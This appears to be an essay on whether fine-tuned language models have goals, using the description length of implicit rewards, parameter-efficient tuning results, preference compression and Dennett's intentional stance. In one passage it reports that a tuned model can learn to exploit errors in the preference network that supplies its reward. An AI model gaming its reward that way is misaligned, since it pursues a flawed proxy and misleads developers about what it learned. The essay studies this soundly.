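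A tuned model also need not contain anything that resembles pursuit of the reward. The same probabilities can come from a device that draws an output from the base model, keeps it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward, and otherwise draws again. In the example, it always keeps the third output and keeps each of the others 13.5% of the time, so the outputs it keeps have exactly the tuned probabilities of 0.22, 0.13 and 0.65. This filter is the reward rewritten as a probability of keeping each output, so if one has a short description, so does the other. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) and Korbak and colleagues both treat KL-regularized training in a similar way, as an update after which the model still predicts text, but conditional on new evidence.

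The hardest case for the conditional test is a reward that needs almost no description once the base model is given. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) uses the base model's log p as the reward in KL-regularized training, so the outputs the model was already most likely to produce get the highest reward. The optimum is p raised to the power 1 + 1/β and renormalized, which is the same sharpening that results from lowering the weight on entropy. Given the base model, this reward takes one line to write, less than almost any real task would need.

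Tomihari and Sato prove that the gain in correct answers from this sharpening depends on how strongly correctness and log p vary together. That relationship appears unreliable. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, fine-tuned models to match the sharpened distribution closely and found the gains noisy and specific to certain models and tasks. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) reports that sampling from a sharpened model can compete with training on a task reward, but that reinforcement learning with log p as the reward is highly unstable. Ranking rewards by conditional length alone would put log p ahead of "solve the problem correctly", even where the two lead to different answers.

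One reply to the prompt objection is to accept that the French-speaking model has a goal, though a very undemanding one. The test would then detect compact regularities of every sort, and another criterion would be needed to distinguish goals from styles. MacDermott and colleagues restrict what a utility may depend on, which would exclude "the output is in French" because the output is the model's own action. Taken strictly, the restriction would also exclude "the answer is correct" for a model that only answers questions.

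A more promising reply is to compare the reward with the shortest rule that picks each word or move without looking ahead. For the French instruction, "choose French words" is as short as the reward, just as "stay put" was as short as the goal ascribed to the cheese-craving stone. For a model tuned to win at chess, the reward is still short, but a rule that gave a good move in each position without considering the opponent's responses would be very long. The comparison therefore counts only the chess model as goal-directed, which matches ordinary judgment. But excluding rules that look ahead is an extra assumption. A program that searches for winning moves is also short, and description length alone gives no reason to exclude it.

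The difference between style and substance also matters for models that developers train on preferences. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares implicit rewards with explicit reward models trained on the same data, which use the same network but compute the reward with an added scoring layer. The implicit rewards were usually less accurate on paraphrased or translated answers, but did as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code. The paper concludes that implicit rewards rely more on the particular tokens in an answer. A developer who wanted a model to prefer helpful answers may therefore get something closer to a preference for certain words.

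Another of their experiments shows that a model can have an implicit reward without being able to achieve it. They trained a model to prefer Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward distinguished correct from incorrect routes 99.3% of the time on new examples, yet the model did not produce a single correct route. Training can multiply the probability of a correct answer a thousandfold and still leave it at one in a billion. "Find a Hamiltonian cycle" is a short rule that fits this model's log-ratios on the tested pairs, but it barely helps predict what the model will write.

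### When the implicit reward differs from the training reward

The inversion returns the training reward only if training reached the optimum. Suppose the developers in the three-output example stop early, when the probabilities are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.40. The formula then gives rewards of 0, 0.09 and 0.52, after we add a constant to set the lowest to zero. The second output now has a higher reward than the first, although the training reward was the same for both. This difference arises only because training stopped early, so an observer would be wrong to include it in the model's goal.

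Limits on what the network can represent produce a similar error. With a reward of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for all others, lowering β moves the theoretical optimum toward the base model's distribution restricted to valid outputs. Dymetman argues that if the network cannot represent that distribution, lowering β tends to concentrate the model on a few valid outputs. Its implicit reward will then penalize the remaining valid outputs, even though the training reward was the same for all valid outputs.

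Without a KL penalty, the training objective no longer has a unique optimal policy. In one of Dymetman's examples, the base model assigns three valid outputs probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. A policy that always produces the first output earns the maximum reward, and so does one that produces all three in their original proportions. The log-ratio of the first policy to the base model is minus infinity on the other two valid outputs. There is also no β to set the scale of the implicit reward.

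In practice, reinforcement learning without a KL penalty still tends to end near the base model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) attribute this to the model learning from its own samples, so training mostly reweights outputs it already produces. The Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba (2026) found in *Sparse but Critical* that a 32-billion-parameter model trained without a KL penalty had almost unchanged next-token probabilities at more than 83% of positions. *Conditioning Predictive Models* remarks that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from the base. The log-ratio can therefore be informative even when the formal derivation doesn't apply.

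The implied reward also depends on the type of penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues show that swapping the two policies in the KL divergence makes the optimal policy something other than an exponential tilt. If the three outputs in the example had rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, the log-ratio formula would return about 0, 0.28 and 0.95 under the reversed penalty. They note that some widely used training methods may have estimated the reversed penalty by mistake.

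Even perfect training can only recover the reward the developers actually used. In training on human feedback, that is usually the output of a second network that predicts people's preferences. Korbak and colleagues point out that such a network is always a proxy and that a language model can learn to exploit its errors. The annotators who supply the preferences also disagree with each other. In two projects that Korbak and colleagues cite, pairs of annotators agreed on 68% and 72% of comparisons. The developers may have intended "Be helpful", but the policy's exact reward includes every quirk of the preference network, and its description could be almost as long as the network's.

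Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate demonstrations, so there is no training reward to recover. Wang and colleagues show that it can still be derived as a special case of learning an implicit reward, but the term meant to keep the model near its base becomes a constant and has no effect on training. In the tool-use experiment by Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, the model fine-tuned on demonstrations ended with a KL divergence from the base of 1.26 nats (units based on natural logarithms), compared with 0.68 for the model that only had a demonstration in its prompt. The fine-tuned model's implicit reward is higher for whatever distinguishes the demonstrations from the base model's usual output, which includes the demonstrators' vocabulary, formatting and mistakes as well as the task they were performing.

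## Measurements of how much fine-tuning adds

Several experiments quantify K(r | p), the description length of a tuned model's implicit reward given the starting model. A file recording everything that training changed, together with the code for applying it, is enough to produce the tuned model from the starting model. The log-ratio of the two models then gives the implicit reward, so K(r | p) is at most the combined length of the file and the code.

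The bound covers the exact log-ratio, including every accidental difference from training, so it needs no tolerance for error. It also excludes the work of finding the update, because the program only has to apply it. However, the program describes the reward by running two models, and a person may not be able to restate that reward as a rule like "1 if the answer is correct".

When the file is very small, the code takes up most of the program. A script of a hundred lines might take 30,000 bits, and the libraries it relies on take far more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues leave the libraries out by treating them as part of the machine that runs the program. The code is the same for every update a given method produces, so it doesn't affect comparisons between those updates, but a 208-bit update doesn't imply that the reward can be described in 208 bits.

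### Training 13 numbers

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained updates as small as a single number. Their method, TinyLoRA, trains fewer numbers than LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common method that freezes the model's large weight matrices and adds to each the product of two thin trained matrices. Even at its smallest setting, LoRA trains about three million numbers for an eight-billion-parameter model.

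1. Factor each weight matrix W by singular value decomposition, which separates the directions in which the matrix acts and orders them by strength. Keep the two strongest, giving fixed factors U, Σ and V.
2. Add UΣRVᵀ to W, where R is a two-by-two matrix that recombines the two directions.
3. Build R as a weighted sum of fixed random matrices, v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …, and train only the weights v₁, v₂ and so on.
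4. Share these weights among many of the network's matrices, or all of them.

The file only has to contain the trained weights, because the factors come from the starting model and a short program with a random seed can regenerate the random matrices. Thirteen weights at 16 bits each take 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GSM8K, a set of 7,500 grade-school word problems. The model wrote four answers to each problem and received a reward of 1 for each correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same problem. Training went through the problems three times, without a KL penalty. For comparison, Morris and colleagues trained updates of the same sizes by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrated answers. At each size they tried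 a range of learning rates, averaged the results over three random seeds, and kept the best.

| Trained numbers | Bits | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 208 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 1,920 | 95% | 84% |

Training just one parameter with reinforcement learning raised performance by about four points. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

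The 13 numbers cannot store memorized answers to the 7,500 problems, since 208 bits is less than 0.03 bits per problem. They hold about as much data as the 26 characters of "Think step by step, please". Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only its style had to change. For instance, a few parameters may be enough to make it write longer answers, which often helps on mathematics. If so, the same objection applies to this result as to a prompt to answer in French.

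A second experiment supports this reading. Morris and colleagues used a setup by Zeng and colleagues to train on 8,523 of the hardest problems from another dataset, MATH. They report that untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 88.2% on GSM8K, compared with 76% in the first experiment. They took the figures for the untrained and fully fine-tuned models from Zeng and colleagues, who ran their own evaluation. The model is the same, so the 12-point difference presumably comes from details such as the prompt template or how the final answer is extracted. With 13 trained numbers, the score is 91.8%, less than four points higher than untrained. Much of the 15-point gain in the first experiment may therefore have come from learning to answer in the form that the grader expected.

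The gains on harder problems are larger. The average score over six benchmarks rises from 40.3% for the untrained model to 50.1% with 13 trained parameters, 53.2% with 196, and 55.2% with full fine-tuning. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, training 13 parameters raised the score from 3.3% to 16.0%. Format seems less likely to explain all of these gains, although their exact size is somewhat uncertain because the baseline is borrowed.

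All these tasks are mathematical, and Morris and colleagues say their findings may not extend to fields such as science or creative writing. The results also depend on the model. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. One possible reason is that Qwen saw similar problems during pretraining. The bound on K(r | p) would still hold in that case, because a starting model that contains more of a task leaves less to describe. But the 208 bits would partly trigger recall, and the figure would reflect Qwen's training as much as the simplicity of "give the correct answer".

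We also can't tell from a small update whether the tuned model has a goal, because the starting model, which takes about 122 billion bits, could already have had one. The same is true of the chess model whose fine-tuning changed only its opening move.

### How much information a reward carries

Morris and colleagues explain the difference between the two training methods by how much information each supplies. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, so the rewards for k sampled answers carry at most k bits. Their GSM8K run had 7,500 problems, 4 samples per problem and 3 passes, so its rewards carried at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes.

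The true figure is lower, because a predictable reward carries less than one bit. If the model is right 76% of the time, the reward carries at most 0.80 bits per sample on average, and at 91% it carries at most 0.44. GRPO also doesn't use all of this information, because it learns nothing from a problem when all four answers get the same reward.

This ceiling holds however many parameters the training changes. Full fine-tuning would alter up to 7.6 billion parameters, but a program could reproduce them all by replaying the run, just as it could rebuild a base model from its corpus. Beyond the starting model and the training code, the program would need the problems and the list of 90,000 rewards. If the problems came with correct answers, it could compute the rewards and wouldn't need the list. Most of the added length would come from the problems. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put their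 enlarged GSM8K training set at about 30 million bits.

A demonstration carries much more information than a reward. The amount is the number of bits needed to encode the demonstration's text using the model's own predictions, which covers every choice of wording. A 200-word solution that takes only half a bit per word to encode still carries 100 bits, few of which may bear on whether the answer is right. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't separate those bits from the rest, so it trains the model on all of them. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps producing new answers, and features unrelated to the reward tend to average out. The implicit reward of a model tuned on demonstrations should therefore take longer to describe, since it includes the demonstrators' habits.

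The explanation fits the results, but Morris and colleagues present it as a hypothesis. They also note that their supervised training used answers from outside the model, and that training on the model's own answers might give different results.

### Starting from a base model

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been through instruction tuning, so the 208 bits cover only the last step of a longer process. Vergara-Browne and colleagues give some idea of what the earlier steps add. They keep their programs short by using the model itself to compress any prompts or training examples, so text the model predicts well takes few bits. Prompts gave the best results at the shortest program lengths, training examples at medium lengths, and stored weight changes at the longest.

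Some of the programs that adapted base models were very short. Without adaptation, the base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, but a 4,358-bit program brought the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. On English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

Reaching a base model's best performance took far longer programs. Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval, a test of following instructions. On GSM8K, the three-billion-parameter SmolLM3 kept improving up to about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of its weights. For the post-trained versions of Olmo3-7B and SmolLM3, programs longer than 10,000 bits made little difference, possibly because their post-training included the training data for both tests. All these lengths are upper bounds, so shorter programs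 may perform equally well.

Morris and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has extra mathematical pretraining but no instruction tuning. With 196 trained parameters, it achieved 29% of the average gain from full fine-tuning, compared with 87% for the instruction-tuned model. With 392, it achieved 70%, compared with 95%. A few thousand bits can still produce much of the gain, but the smallest updates work much less well without earlier instruction tuning.

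### Sparse and low-rank updates

Reinforcement learning that can change every parameter also makes updates that look small. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after such training. The training left between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters unchanged, counting differences of up to 0.00001 as no change. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

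They then repeated the training while freezing the parameters that had not changed the first time. In two experiments, every parameter of the resulting model was within 0.0001 of its value after the first training run. Updates were sparse mainly when the training data resembled what the model would write anyway, including when supervised fine-tuning used the model's own successful answers. KL penalties had little effect on sparsity.

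A sparse update can still take many bits to describe. If fine-tuning changes 20% of the parameters in a seven-billion-parameter model, recording which ones changed takes about 5 billion bits, and recording their new values at 16 bits each takes another 22 billion. The total is about a quarter of the model's own size. By contrast, TinyLoRA can change every entry of the matrices it adapts, yet its whole update takes only 208 bits to describe.

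Rank is no better as a measure of length. A matrix has rank one if all its rows are multiples of a single row, and full rank if no row is a combination of the others. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates had on average more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. But one line of code can generate a full-rank matrix, such as the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

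In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only the strongest direction of each matrix's update from reinforcement learning and scaled it up to the size of the original update. The models kept about 99% of their reasoning performance on average. The method did not work for supervised fine-tuning or for distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs. This result is compatible with the previous finding, despite seeming to contradict it, because rank counts every direction equally, however weak.

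Cai and colleagues describe the result as recovering over 99% of the gains from training, but their measure divides the reduced model's accuracy by the fully trained model's accuracy. If training raised accuracy from 60% to 75%, a model with no update would score 80% on this measure. A rank-one update is also much longer than 208 bits. For an eight-billion-parameter model, it has about three million numbers, roughly as many as the smallest LoRA update, and takes some 48 million bits.

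A later explanation of why updates are sparse weakens the link between sparsity and simple rewards. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity Through the Lens of Fisher*, use Fisher information to measure how sensitive a model's outputs are to each parameter. Fisher information is the average squared rate at which the log-probability of the model's own outputs changes with the parameter. They prove that the expected training step for a parameter is at most the square root of its Fisher information times a factor that depends on how much the reward varies. Many parameters have low Fisher information because they shift the logits of all likely next tokens by similar amounts, which barely changes the probabilities.

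In a test on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the 1% of parameters with the highest Fisher information included 47% of the 1% with the largest gradients, compared with 1% expected by chance. Training only the top 0.1%, selected before training began, produced 85% of the improvement from full training, and training the top 5% produced 99%. The positions of the selected parameters don't need to be stored, because a program can compute them from the starting model and some prompts. But 0.1% of this model is still 1.7 million numbers, or about 27 million bits at 16 bits each.

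Because the Fisher information does not depend on the reward, the bound constrains the same parameters under any reward that varies as much, even an arbitrary one that no short program could compute. Sparsity is therefore weak evidence about whether the reward is simple. The bound covers only a single training step. Zhang and colleagues cite work that attributes some of the sparsity to limited numerical precision and the choice of optimizer.

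### Evidence that implicit rewards depend on wording

Razin and colleagues found that implicit reward models are weak on paraphrased and translated answers. This counts against the idea that training on preferences produces a short, general reward. A rule such as "prefer the more helpful answer" applies equally well to a translation, so it can't be a full description of what these models learned.

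Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness to the training step. In an explicit reward model, raising the reward for one answer also raises it for answers that the network represents similarly. In an implicit reward model, the effect depends more on which tokens the answers share, so training on one answer can leave the reward for a paraphrase unchanged or lower it.

Their Hamiltonian-cycle experiment is evidence against the explanation that implicit reward models do worse because they have to generate good answers as well as recognize them. They also prove that an implicit reward model can judge every answer correctly even if its chance of producing a correct one rises by no more than a fixed factor.

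A preference for particular words could have a short description, and the experiments did not measure the description length of the rewards. A list of favored words would hardly explain why the implicit models performed well on mathematics and code. The evidence suggests that the rewards combine general criteria with habits of wording, and the habits probably take up much of the description.

### Writing preferences down as principles

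We can test more directly whether preferences have a short description by trying to write one. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts from pairs of answers, each labelled with the one people preferred. A language model proposes principles that might explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method merges similar principles, tests how well each predicts the recorded choices, and keeps the best few as a "constitution". A language model then uses it to judge new pairs.

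On ordinary preferences, the constitution didn't improve on GPT-4o's own judgment, which already agreed with people. Reversing all the recorded preferences gave a more informative test. GPT-4o's unaided choices then agreed with 27% of them, and a constitution derived from 65 examples raised this to 66%. A judge that reversed GPT-4o's usual choices would have agreed with 73%, so the principle "pick the answer you like less" is shorter than the constitution and fits the reversed preferences better.

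A stricter standard is whether a constitution saves more bits than it takes to write down. Recording a choice between two answers takes one bit. With a judge that is right 66% of the time, it takes about 0.92 bits, a saving of about 0.075, because only the judge's errors need to be encoded. A constitution of five 50-character principles takes 2,000 bits as plain text, so it would need about 27,000 comparisons to save as many bits as it takes up. Findeis and colleagues call their constitutions lossy and point out that several different constitutions may fit the same data, and that none of them is necessarily what the annotators had in mind.

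Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) developed the approach further in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, deriving about 60 criteria from 70 preference pairs. They grouped the criteria under five headings and gave them to Qwen3-8B as instructions for judging. The model's accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench2 rose from 74.4% to 80.9%. A reward model built on the same network and trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.2%. Xie and colleagues conclude that preferences are highly compressible.

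The comparison supports this only given a capable judge. Qwen3-8B scored 74.4% with no criteria, and a general judging prompt written by people raised its score to 78.9%. The best trained reward model in the comparison scored 86.5%, so the criteria miss something that training can capture. As with fine-tuning, the written criteria are short because another model supplies most of the information.

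*What's In My Human Feedback?* reports that a small number of human-readable features account for most of the preference signal in seven datasets of annotators' preferences. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* finds that five to ten concepts account for much of the signal in six datasets. One of those concepts, "provides a multi-paragraph response using headers", describes a style.

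Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, measured how much of the variation among options a short list of named qualities can account for. The method represents each option as a list of numbers and finds the directions that correspond to qualities such as "emotional depth". Ten to fifteen qualities accounted for 14% to 17% of the variation among moral dilemmas, films and wines, but fifteen accounted for only 6% of the variation among language-model answers. These percentages include differences between options that people may not care about. In experiments with about 900 people, a preference model predicted choices about dilemmas and films better when it was restricted to the named qualities, so most of the remaining variation may not have mattered to them. Those experiments did not include language-model answers.

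## The intentional stance and the agents-versus-devices test

A list of principles is a good account of someone's preferences if it predicts their choices and is much shorter than a record of those choices. Daniel Dennett applied a similar standard to goals of every kind, in work that began in the 1970s. In 2018 Orseau, McGill and Legg turned his idea into a way to calculate the probability that a system is an agent.

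### Three ways to predict a system

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett describes three "stances" that an opponent can take toward a chess computer. From the physical stance, the opponent predicts the next move from the state of the circuits and the laws of physics, which is possible in principle but impractically laborious. From the design stance, the opponent follows the program's instructions and assumes that every part does its job. This prediction fails if a part is broken. From the intentional stance, the opponent assumes that the machine has information about the board and the goal of winning, and predicts that it will make the best move. This prediction can fail even when every part works, because the program may be badly designed. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of the time were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the physical or design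 stance.

The intentional stance requires no knowledge of mechanisms. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, anyone can predict that it will go to the cheese.

On this account, successful prediction justifies ascribing a goal. Dennett argues in *True Believers* (1981) that a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of its behavior. As an example, he ascribes to the lectern in his lecture room the belief that it stands at the center of the civilized world and the desire to remain there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everybody already knew that it would, and Dennett chose the belief and desire to fit.

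Dennett uses the thermostat as a borderline case. He grants it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. Even these are too specific, because the same control unit could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if connected to different equipment. Dennett then imagines giving the thermostat an eye that notices shivering occupants, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition leaves fewer alternative interpretations of what its beliefs are about. He sees no particular point at which the thermostat begins to have real beliefs about the room.

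Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a stricter "unity condition". An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many different stimuli. A physiological description is unlikely to show what these behaviors have in common, but the goal of getting food does. A thermostat closes its switch by the same mechanism every time, so the mechanism already unifies its behavior and a goal adds no further unity. Bennett's condition is close to a claim about length, since the animal's goal replaces a long list of rules and the thermostat's goal replaces only one.

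### Goals as compressed descriptions

Dennett made the connection with description length explicit in *Real Patterns* (1991). He printed several images, each with ten rows of ninety dots. His program alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, which produces five black bars, and then added random noise. Listing the color of every dot takes 900 bits. One can also give the rule for the bars and then list the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

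How much noise a pattern can contain and still count as real depends on the code used to describe it. Giving the position of an exception takes about 10 bits, so a plain list of positions stops saving space at roughly 90 exceptions. A code adapted to the frequency of exceptions can save space with more of them. If noise has reversed a quarter of the dots, the exceptions take about 730 bits in this code, and the bars are still a real pattern as long as the rule takes fewer than 170. If noise has reversed half the dots, the exceptions take all 900 bits, so the code saves no space.

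Dennett also explains why naming one of the images "F" and transmitting only that letter would not compress it. A naming system has to cover every possible image of 900 dots, so its names would need 900 bits. A planner that contains the whole policy fails the simplicity test for a similar reason.

This scheme applies to goals because any probabilistic prediction can serve as a code. An efficient code uses log₂(1/p) bits for an event that the predictor gave probability p, so better predictions shorten the record. A goal is then a real pattern if stating the goal and the planner, plus recording whatever they fail to predict, takes fewer bits than listing the actions directly.

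Dennett estimates that the intentional stance usually eliminates about ninety percent of the legal moves in chess. If it never eliminated the move played, it would save log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, per move. Suppose that the rules of chess, the goal of winning and a simple planner together take 20,000 bits to state. The savings would then equal the length of the ascription after about 6,000 moves, or 150 games of 40 moves. An observer who already knows chess needs far fewer moves, because only the goal remains to be stated.

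The philosopher James McAllister notes that Dennett used two criteria for real patterns, economy of description and projectability. A projectable pattern also holds for data the observer has not yet seen. Desires ascribed to the lectern can be made to fit any record of its past, but they never improve predictions about it.

Dennett's criterion differs from the comparison of K(R) with K(π) because it concerns patterns in a single signal, whereas K(π) measures the complexity of the policy that produces the signal. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* points out Dennett's focus on a single signal and notes that a random process is much easier to describe than its output. "Toss a fair coin" completely describes the process, however long the record of its results. Similarly, a policy that picks every word at random has a tiny K, although no program could compress the text it writes. Whether a behavior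 counts as complicated therefore depends on whether the observer wants to reproduce the policy or one sample of its output.

### What depends on the observer

Dennett originally wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. A chess computer would then have a goal relative to its opponent but not relative to a sufficiently patient engineer. Dennett credits the philosopher Robert Nozick with a form of the objection that this makes goals depend on the observer. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street would not need to ascribe beliefs or desires to anyone there, so from their point of view people would have no more goals than thermostats do.

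Dennett replies that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. Suppose the Martians predict every finger movement of a broker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. They may still fail to see that countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have had the same effect on the market. He also imagines a prediction contest in which a human and a Martian overhear a woman on the telephone. The caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and she asks the caller to bring a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only by tracing every vehicle that might have collided with the car on the way.

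The reply is strong when observers differ only in how they perceive or encode the data. If someone rewrites one of Dennett's images in hexadecimal digits, a human reader can no longer see the bars. But a short program can convert the digits back, so the length of the shortest description hardly changes.

The reply is weaker where observers differ in computing power. One of Dennett's examples uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. Mathematicians have shown that a general-purpose computer can exist in such a grid, so a chess program can too. A version that also copies itself would occupy about 10¹³ cells. An observer who has the starting configuration can compute its entire future from the rule, with no further information. Treating the configuration as a chess player saves an enormous amount of calculation, and it lets someone make predictions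 from the board position alone, which takes about 240 bits to describe. But a Martian who has the configuration and can calculate without effort gains nothing from either saving. The example suggests that an account of goals should count computing time as well as length.

Dennett also accepts that two real patterns can compete, and he leaves the choice between them "up to the observer". In his example, Jones uses a simple rule and tolerates many errors, while Brown uses a complicated rule and makes fewer. Both would get rich by betting on their predictions. But if they agree to reproduce the data exactly, they can choose the rule with the shorter total description, including the corrections for its errors. The choice is a matter of taste only if they disagree about how much detail to preserve. Suppose Jones's rule takes 100 bits and is wrong about 10% of the dots, while Brown's takes 300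 bits and is wrong about 5%. For 900 dots, Jones's total is shorter, at about 520 bits to Brown's 560. For 9,000 dots, Brown's is shorter, at about 2,880 bits to Jones's 4,320.

Some interpretations would still tie. Dennett imagines two interpretations of a woman, Ella, that predict her behavior equally well over many years but disagree about whether she will take her own life. He holds that even the outcome need not show which interpretation was better, since each has failed elsewhere. The same is true of description length, because an event to which an interpretation gave a probability of one in a thousand adds about 10 bits to its total, however much the event matters.

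Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, argues that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate to account for the intuition that beliefs and desires are real. That criticism seems fair if a goal has to be something definite inside the system. But a test of goal-directedness needs only that observers measure the same saving once they have agreed on a programming language, on what they already know and on the level of detail. Abel and colleagues call a set of such commitments a reference frame. They suggest that Dennett's view could become a rule for choosing a frame by its predictive or explanatory power, but they find it unclear which rules of this kind are defensible.

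### Devices, agents and Bayes' rule

Orseau and colleagues leave out the design stance and treat the choice of stance as a comparison between two families of hypotheses. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs, then calculates how probable the outputs would be if the system were a device and if it were an agent.

1. A device is a program that gives a probability to each possible output, given everything that has happened so far. If its program is ℓ bits long, it gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so every extra bit halves the weight. The weighted sum of the probabilities that all devices give to the recorded outputs is the device mixture, M_d.
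2. An agent consists of a reward function and a planner. The planner has a model of the environment, which may improve with experience. It works out which action leads to the highest expected total of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. It takes the best action with probability 1 − ε and one of the others with probability ε. The calculation averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1, so the observer does not need to know how error-prone the agent is.
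3. The agent mixture, M_g, is the weighted sum over all reward functions. The weights can be 2^−ℓ again, where ℓ is now the length of the reward function, or they can be equal if the list of goals is finite.
4. Both families start with a probability of one half. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent is M_g / (M_d + M_g), and the odds are simply M_g / M_d.

The device mixture builds on the prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The mixture never predicts much worse than its best member. If a 1,000-bit device predicts every output with certainty, the mixture can encode the whole record in at most 1,000 bits, however long the record becomes.

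Allowing the planner to make errors lowers the probability of a perfect record under the correct goal. Suppose there are four possible actions, one of which is always best. A record of ten best actions out of ten has a probability of 1/11 under the correct goal. A particular record with one error has a probability of 1/330, because the error could have occurred at any of the ten steps and been any of the three wrong actions. Under random guessing, either record has a probability of about one in a million.

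Orseau and colleagues point out a problem with penalizing programs only for their length. A device can be any program, including one that contains a planner and a goal. The device mixture can therefore imitate any agent for a fixed extra penalty, roughly the length of the planner, and an agent's lead can never exceed that penalty. A "speed prior", which also penalizes programs for their running time, greatly weakens this effect.

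### A reactive network with a short goal

AlphaGo's policy network shows that the test compares descriptions of a system rather than its mechanisms. The network takes a board position as input and outputs a move. Without AlphaGo's search, it examines no future positions, so its mechanism is as reactive as a thermostat's. Orseau and colleagues still count it as goal-directed because describing its goal takes far less space than listing its weights.

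They did not run the calculation for AlphaGo, but invented figures show that the result can depend on how many moves are described. Suppose that a network has four million weights of 16 bits each, or 64 million bits in total, that there are 250 legal moves per turn, and that the network finds the best move half the time. Describing it as an agent takes about 5 bits per move, 1 bit to record whether the move was the best and an average of 4 to identify it if it was not. A plain list of the moves would take about 8 bits per move. Describing the network as a device takes 64 million bits for the weights, which then predict every move. The agent description is therefore shorter for roughly the first 13 million moves, after which the device description is shorter.

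Given enough data, the verdict would also switch from "agent" to "device" for any other agent whose errors follow from its mechanism, much as the longer and more accurate rule won the contest between Jones and Brown once there were enough dots. After 13 million moves, the goal would still save 3 bits on every move, and the verdict would be "device" only because something else had become more informative. Neither of the test's two families includes a description that starts from the goal and then corrects it.

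### The gridworld experiments

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a small grid with walls and four balloons, colored red, green, blue and magenta. A triangle moves up, down, left or right, and the experimenters steered it along paths they chose. Each agent hypothesis is that the triangle is heading for a particular balloon. The planner in these hypotheses uses the complete map. A device's only inputs are the type of cell in front of it (six types) and its own last move (four moves), which makes 24 possible contexts.

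The table gives the negative logarithm of each path's probability, in nats, so a lower number means a higher probability. Every nat of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

| Path | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for a device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Slow route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
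| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for a device |
| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |
| Switching goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |

For the straight path, for example, the difference is 6.85 nats, which is a factor of about 940 (e^6.85) in favor of the agent. An observer who initially thought devices a thousand times more likely than agents would end up almost undecided.

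The test's verdicts mostly agree with intuition, but its odds do not measure how goal-directed a system is. The slow route took 66 steps when 36 were enough, yet its odds favored an agent about a hundred times more strongly than the straight path's did. A longer path can supply more evidence. The odds reflect how confident the observer is that a goal helps explain the behavior, and that confidence can be very high even for a clumsy agent.

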